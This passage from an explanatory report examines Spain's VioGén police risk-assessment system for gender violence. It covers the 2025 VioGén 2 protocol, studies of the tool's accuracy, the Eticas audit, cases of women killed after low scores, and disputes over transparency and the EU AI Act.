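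Between 2021 and 2024 the ministry added separate instructions on men who attack several women or the same woman repeatedly, on victims whom the police find hard to protect, and on closing cases. By January 2025 the police had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments for about 831,500 women, an average of eight to nine each.

The next version, VioGén 2, combines a redesigned digital platform with a new protocol, according to Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025). The ministry signed the protocol on 15 January 2025, and it took effect on 30 June. It merges the separate instructions into one text and sets explicit rules for supervised cases.

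The most visible change is that the lowest of the five old risk levels, "not appreciated", is gone. It meant that a woman's risk was no higher than in the general population, but some women given this rating later suffered serious attacks. The new lowest level, "low", means the risk faced by an average woman within a specific population of victims. The ministry divides this level in two according to whether court measures are in force, which determines how soon the police must reassess the case.

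The new label is more accurate, since a woman who has just reported a violent partner is hardly in the same position as the general population. But the new name alone does not protect her, and the measures for low risk still begin with the guidance, information and assistance that any other citizen would get. The change also makes "low" a broader category, so a rise in low-risk cases after June 2025 may only reflect the removal of the old level.

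The protocol also regulates when the police may tell a woman that earlier victims have reported the same man. The risk must be extreme, high, or medium with special relevance, and the violence must be serious. Four indicators must also be present: threats or plans to harm her, exaggerated jealousy, a violent record or addictions, and her stated intention to leave. The earlier reports must date from the previous five years. If these conditions are met, the officer may tell her only that the man appears in VioGén, not what he did.

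### The revision announced in December 2026

The Interior Ministry has set up a committee that examines the circumstances of each killing, according to its news page on VioGén. On 1 December 2026, two days after the general election, the acting interior minister, Fernando Grande-Marlaska, announced a new police assessment within VioGén 2. RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026) reported that it will include indicators such as digital harassment and economic control. Men had killed at least 50 female partners or ex-partners in Spain that year.

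The 2025 protocol already tells officers to assess the risk when a man threatens or harasses a woman online, and the earlier form covered economic dependence. But measuring dependence can miss economic control, because a woman with a good salary could score nothing for dependence even if the man takes her wages.

*El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that the new risk factors follow an analysis of dozens of killings and attempted killings. Such an analysis can show which warning signs the police missed. To decide how many points to give each sign, the ministry also needs comparable cases in which nobody tried to kill the woman, as in the research on the H-Scale. Otherwise it may give a lot of weight to behaviour that is common among all the men women report. Because the software does not learn, officials have to set the new weights and check the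 cut-offs themselves. The ministry is still preparing the protocol, and it will be up to the next government to put it into effect.

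## What tests and audits of VioGén found, and what remains secret

Most of the published evidence on VioGén's accuracy comes from people who built it or work with the Interior Ministry, because only they have had the case records. They follow women for some months after a complaint and count how often the police record another attack by the same man. Outsiders have had to start from cases in which a woman was killed and look back at what the police and the courts had done.

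### What the developers measured

Until 2019 the police used the VPR4.0 form, whose construction López Ossorio described in his doctoral thesis. According to the summary in Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), he studied 3,907 women who had reported violence in the autumn of 2015 and followed their cases until the end of April 2016. He used 60% of the cases to build the model and the rest to check it. Liberatore, Rodríguez-Lorenzo and colleagues (2021), who include a ministry official, say VioGén's forecasts are based on a small number of observations.

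*Protocol for the police gender violence risk assessment (VPR4.0)* (2019) reported a larger test, covering 7,147 new complaints over 320 days. The police recorded new violence in 14.3% of the cases, more than half of it within three months. The form had given a warning in 79% of the cases with recorded new violence (its sensitivity) and no warning in 35% of the cases without it (its specificity). The area under the curve was 0.62, which means that a random woman whose partner attacked again had a 62% chance of having a higher score than a random woman whose partner did not. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect tool 1.

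For 10,000 women, those rates work out as follows:

| | New violence | No new violence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1,130 | 5,570 | 6,700 |
| No warning | 300 | 3,000 | 3,300 |
| **Total** | **1,430** | **8,570** | **10,000** |

The form gives no warning for 300 of the 1,430 women whose partners attack again. A woman with a warning has a 17% chance of new violence, compared with 9% for a woman without one and 14.3% for all the women assessed. The score therefore separates women by risk, but not by much.

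The researchers probably counted "low" risk as a warning, because two thirds of the women in this calculation get a warning, yet in 2019 only about one active case in nine was at medium risk or above. If so, many of the 1,130 correct warnings would have led to little more than advice and a telephone call.

The H-Scale, the separate calculation for lethal violence, did better. *Intimate Partner Homicide Risk Assessment by Police in Spain* (López-Ossorio, González-Álvarez and colleagues, 2021) reported a sensitivity of 84%, a specificity of 60% and an area under the curve of 0.80. But killings are so rare that even a good tool produces many false alarms and flags more women than police could guard. The ministry says about 0.03% of the women in VioGén were later killed, or 30 in every 100,000. At the published rates, the scale would flag 25 of those 30 women, along with about 40,000 women whose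 partners would not kill them.

### Why protection distorts the figures

These studies measure what happened after the police had acted on the score, which can make the tool look less accurate than it is. Suppose 100 women receive a high score, 40 of them would be attacked if nobody intervened, and patrols prevent 20 of those attacks. A researcher would see 20 attacks and 80 apparent false alarms, although 20 of those 80 women would have been attacked without the patrols.

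The records also leave out violence that the police never learned about, so a woman who is too frightened to report a second time counts as safe. Women at higher risk levels see the police more often, so the police may be more likely to hear of a new attack and record it.

The obvious remedy would be to give similar women different levels of protection at random and compare the results. Eticas notes that researchers who tried machine learning on VioGén's data ruled this out on legal, ethical and social grounds. The ministry claims that VioGén reduces violence, pointing out that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. Better protection may well have contributed to that drop, but without a comparison group nobody can say how much of it is due to the score.

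### The audit from outside

Eticas asked the ministry for information and a meeting in 2018, and got the meeting only after a member of Congress helped. It then offered to do a free, confidential internal audit. Officials responded well to the offer but never accepted it. In 2021, Eticas and the Ana Bella Foundation, which runs a network of women who have survived gender violence, began an audit without the ministry's data.

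The auditors interviewed 31 women who had gone through VioGén between 2019 and 2021, and surveyed seven lawyers. More than 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Some had answered it in shock straight after an assault, and one had an anxiety attack and went to hospital. Another said police in one city refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country. Officers in a second city took the complaint, and she received a high risk score. About a third of the women never learned their risk level. The 2025 protocol requires officers to tell women their risk level.

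The women came through the Ana Bella network, so the percentages don't represent victims in general. But the interviews confirm how much a score depends on what a frightened woman manages to say.

Eticas also concluded that only one in seven women who sought police protection in 2021 received it, counting women as effectively protected only if their cases were rated medium risk or above. In its table, 12.9% of active cases are at those levels, which is closer to one in eight. Multiplying that share by the 21.7% of victims who report their attacker gives its other headline figure, that about 3% of all victims get effective protection. The 3% figure is a rough estimate because it combines a survey about women's whole lives with the cases open in a single year.

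The audit found that López Ossorio had set the VPR4.0 cut-offs with three aims: to miss few dangerous cases, to put most serious cases at medium or above, and to match the number of women at each level to the resources available. The designers therefore considered resources when they fixed the cut-offs, but nothing in the audit shows that the software adjusts them when a budget shrinks. Eticas went too far when it inferred that VioGén "only gives the number of 'extreme' risk scores it can afford". The role of resources in setting the cut-offs is still important, because it means a "low" rating partly reflects how many women the police can protect.

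Eticas cited the 95% figure for officers' reliance on the score, along with a study suggesting that officers deferred to the software more when the pandemic increased their workload. Eticas recommended that officers write down their reasons whether or not they change the result.

### What the killings could show

Eticas based its statistics on public court records of women killed by partners or ex-partners between 2009 and 2019, leaving out Catalonia and the Basque Country, where VioGén did not operate. It found 126 women who had previously reported the man who killed them. Of these, 55 had a protection order and 71 did not.

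Eticas called the 71 cases false negatives, which normally means cases that the tool rated as low risk and in which the violence recurred. But the court records did not contain the risk scores, and judges decide whether to grant protection orders. The comparison therefore tests the police and the courts together, as Eticas acknowledged when describing its method.

Its most striking finding was that only 6 of the 21 women without children had a protection order, compared with 48 of the 100 who had children. Eticas wrote that women without children were "systematically assigned lower risk scores", but these records can't establish that. The numbers are also so small that four more orders for women without children would have closed the gap, and a difference of this size would arise by chance about one time in ten. Women with and without underage children had orders at almost the same rate,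 44% and 45%. The finding is a good reason to check the ministry's data, but it isn't evidence of bias in the formula.

Looking only at killings also leaves out the women the police saved, which is a deeper problem. Suppose the police recognise 100 women in mortal danger and save 90 of them. The sample would include only the ten they failed to save, along with the women killed after the police overlooked the danger, so the system could look terrible even though most of the women it identified were saved. The sample also contains no false alarms, so it cannot show whether the police could have protected more women without overwhelming their officers.

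When Eticas later submitted the audit in a dispute over access to information, the ministry called it a "supposed" external audit. It said it could not judge where the data came from or how reliable the results were, and that the assessment did not fit the system's design under the law. These objections are hard to accept because the ministry had refused to supply better data.

Nearly all the deaths in the sample occurred before the H-Scale began in March 2019, and the interviews ended long before VioGén 2 took effect. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of VioGén 2. In February 2023, the People's Party, then in opposition, called in Congress for an outside audit, according to the party's *Ana Vázquez insta al Gobierno a realizar una auditoría externa* (2023). In April 2026, Ground News' *The new VioGén-2 system will improve risk assessment in gender-based violence* (2026)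 reported a ministry contract to review and improve the new version's instruments. The contractor may test them well, but the public will learn little unless the ministry publishes the results.

### Lobna Hemid's low score

A 2024 New York Times investigation of VioGén opened with the case of Lobna Hemid, a mother of four living near Madrid, whose husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in January 2022. She told the police that he regularly punched and kicked her. An officer went through VioGén's 35 questions, the software rated her risk as low, and she went home without further protection.

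Her husband spent that night in custody and was released the next day. A few days later Hemid obtained a restraining order, but he moved into a flat less than 500 metres away and kept threatening her, according to her family and friends. Her brother-in-law said he asked her public lawyer for help and was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Seven weeks after the complaint, her husband stabbed her to death and killed himself.

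The police have not released Hemid's risk assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether the officer entered wrong answers or the formula gave the right answers too little weight. The police wrote in their report that Hemid was tired and wanted to go home. Her neighbours said nobody had interviewed them, and nobody had spoken to the staff at her children's school, who had seen signs of trouble. Whatever the score had been, somebody could have acted when her husband ignored the order.

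Her case also shows the flaw in Eticas's measure. She had a restraining order, so Eticas would have counted her as a woman whose danger the system had detected, even though her score was low.

The Times looked for other such cases. The ministry said that 247 of the 990 women killed by partners or ex-partners since 2007 had been through VioGén, but would not disclose their scores. In judicial reports from 2010 to 2022, The Times found scores for 98 women who were killed, 55 of whom had been rated at negligible or low risk.

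Of the 98 women killed for whom the Times found a score, 55 had been rated at negligible or low risk. Those two levels also held 83% of the 92,000 active cases at the time. If the scores were unrelated to the danger, about 81 of the 98 women would have been in those levels. The figures for cases and killings cover different years, and the 98 women are not a random sample, but the comparison suggests that the score does identify some of the danger. Many victims still have low scores because most women are in the lowest levels, where a small risk for each of them adds up to many deaths.

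The ministry objected that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. These are fair objections to blaming the first score, but a killing long afterward may still point to a failure in the follow-up, since the police are supposed to repeat the assessment while a case is active. The ministry also said homicide is too rare to predict accurately, and the interior minister said he had "absolute confidence" in the system.

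No score could have helped most of the victims. The Times reported that the other 743 women killed, three quarters of the total, had cases that never reached the police. Some may have reported to the Catalan or Basque police, who did not use VioGén. But Eticas left out those regions and still found that 73% of the victims had made no earlier report. A better formula would help such women only if more of them felt able to go to the police.

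### When the state is liable

In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman, who lived near Seville, told the police that her husband had punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later her husband killed her in front of their children. In 2020 her family won a judgment against the state for failing to adequately measure her risk and protect her, according to The Star.

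The judgment concerned an inadequate assessment and inadequate protection, and the state could not avoid responsibility by pointing to the software. It did not make the state liable for every attack that follows a low score. A killing can follow even an accurate assessment, because about one in a hundred cases correctly given a 1% risk of a killing will end in one. Families therefore have a reason to seek the form and the officer's notes, since they would need to show what the police knew and how they used it.

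### What the public can see

Much about VioGén is public. The 2025 protocol is online, as is the ministry's guide to the earlier forms, Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (2020). *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, by González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, explains how the developers built and tested VPR4.0. López Ossorio's thesis gives the cut-offs for that form; a total above 45.284, for example, meant extreme risk. The Ministerio de Igualdad publishes the number of cases at each risk level.

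The ministry has not released the current weights, the individual case records or the scores of the women who were killed. It also does not regularly publish how many women at each risk level suffered another attack, although it has such figures. It told the Times that 8% of women at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk had reported further harm.

In November 2022 Eticas asked for VioGén's technical specification, anonymised data, audits and data protection impact assessment. The ministry refused to release the data, arguing that someone could identify the women and men involved and that release would harm national security, public security and the prevention of crime. It said it had never carried out an impact assessment and did not need one for a system that began in 2007. It added that VioGén was not AI but a "mere algorithm" of a kind in use since the nineteenth century.

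In August 2023, the Transparency Council ordered the ministry to hand over the technical specification, which the ministry had already said it could supply (*Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG*, 2023). It rejected the rest of the complaint on the ground that the documents did not exist, and left open whether the law required them to exist. That finding is odd for the audits, since the ministry had also argued that releasing them would endanger security. The Council did not rule on the anonymised data because Eticas had not challenged the ministry's refusal to release it.

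In February 2023 Civio made a narrower request, for the questionnaire and the protocol for using it, and received nothing. The ministry first called them internal working documents, then argued that attackers could use them to learn how the police assess risk and get around the protection. In October, in another *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (2023), the Council rejected the first argument but accepted the second, citing a "principle of caution" at a time of rising violence.

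Civio had pointed out that doctoral theses already published this material, and Eticas had attached the 35-question form to its audit the year before. The Council did not explain what further harm a man could do with an official copy. It accepted a general claim of harm, although it quoted its own rule that a public body must show a specific and assessable one.

### Whether the BOSCO judgment reaches a police tool

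The refusal of Civio's request would be harder to defend today. In the BOSCO case, the Tribunal Supremo required the state to identify the harm and weigh it against the public interest, and it rejected arguments based on dangers that would apply to any program. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) goes further, interpreting the judgment as dismantling secrecy based on intellectual property and national security. But the security argument for secrecy is stronger for VioGén than it was for BOSCO. If a man knew that threats of suicide added many points to his risk score, he might avoid making them in writing or press his partner not to mention them.

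The argument for secrecy is much stronger for the weights than for the questions, which are already public, but it is weaker for old weights the police no longer use. A court could therefore order the release of the VPR4.0 formula while keeping the current one secret, or let researchers examine the current one under a duty of confidentiality.

Publishing VioGén's source code would be less informative than publishing BOSCO's, because only data on later attacks can show whether VioGén's weights are sensible. The BOSCO judgment gives less support for releasing that data, because the judges relied on the fact that source code contains no personal information. Case records contain a great deal of it, and removing names may not hide the identities of those involved when newspapers have reported a killing. A table of later attacks by risk level and type of victim would avoid most of this problem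 and would let researchers answer Eticas's question about women without children.

No such case appears to be planned. Civio is preparing new requests based on the judgment, but *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) lists only social security and employment systems as targets.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act could force some of this into the open without a lawsuit, but only if BOSCO and VioGén count as AI. The Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce results such as predictions or decisions. Quintana Carretero (2026), in *Transparencia y derecho de acceso a la información pública*, includes programs built on predefined logical rules in his account of AI. He wrote the BOSCO judgment, so his view may carry weight. But the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, a description that fits BOSCO well.

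It is harder to say whether VioGén counts as AI, because its weights come from statistics on past cases but the software does not learn once it is running. Eticas argued in 2023 that the statistical weights made it AI under the draft EU AI Act, which listed statistical methods. The final text dropped the list, so the argument is now weaker.

If VioGén is AI, it fits almost exactly into the Act's high-risk category for systems that the police use to assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. BOSCO would probably belong in another high-risk category, for systems that determine eligibility for essential public benefits. High-risk systems need technical documentation, human oversight and an entry in an EU register. The public could read BOSCO's entry, but entries for police systems go into a restricted section that only the authorities can see.

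The high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since moved to delay them until December 2027. Systems that public authorities already use have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their designers change them significantly after the rules start to apply. A major revision of VioGén could therefore bring its deadline forward.
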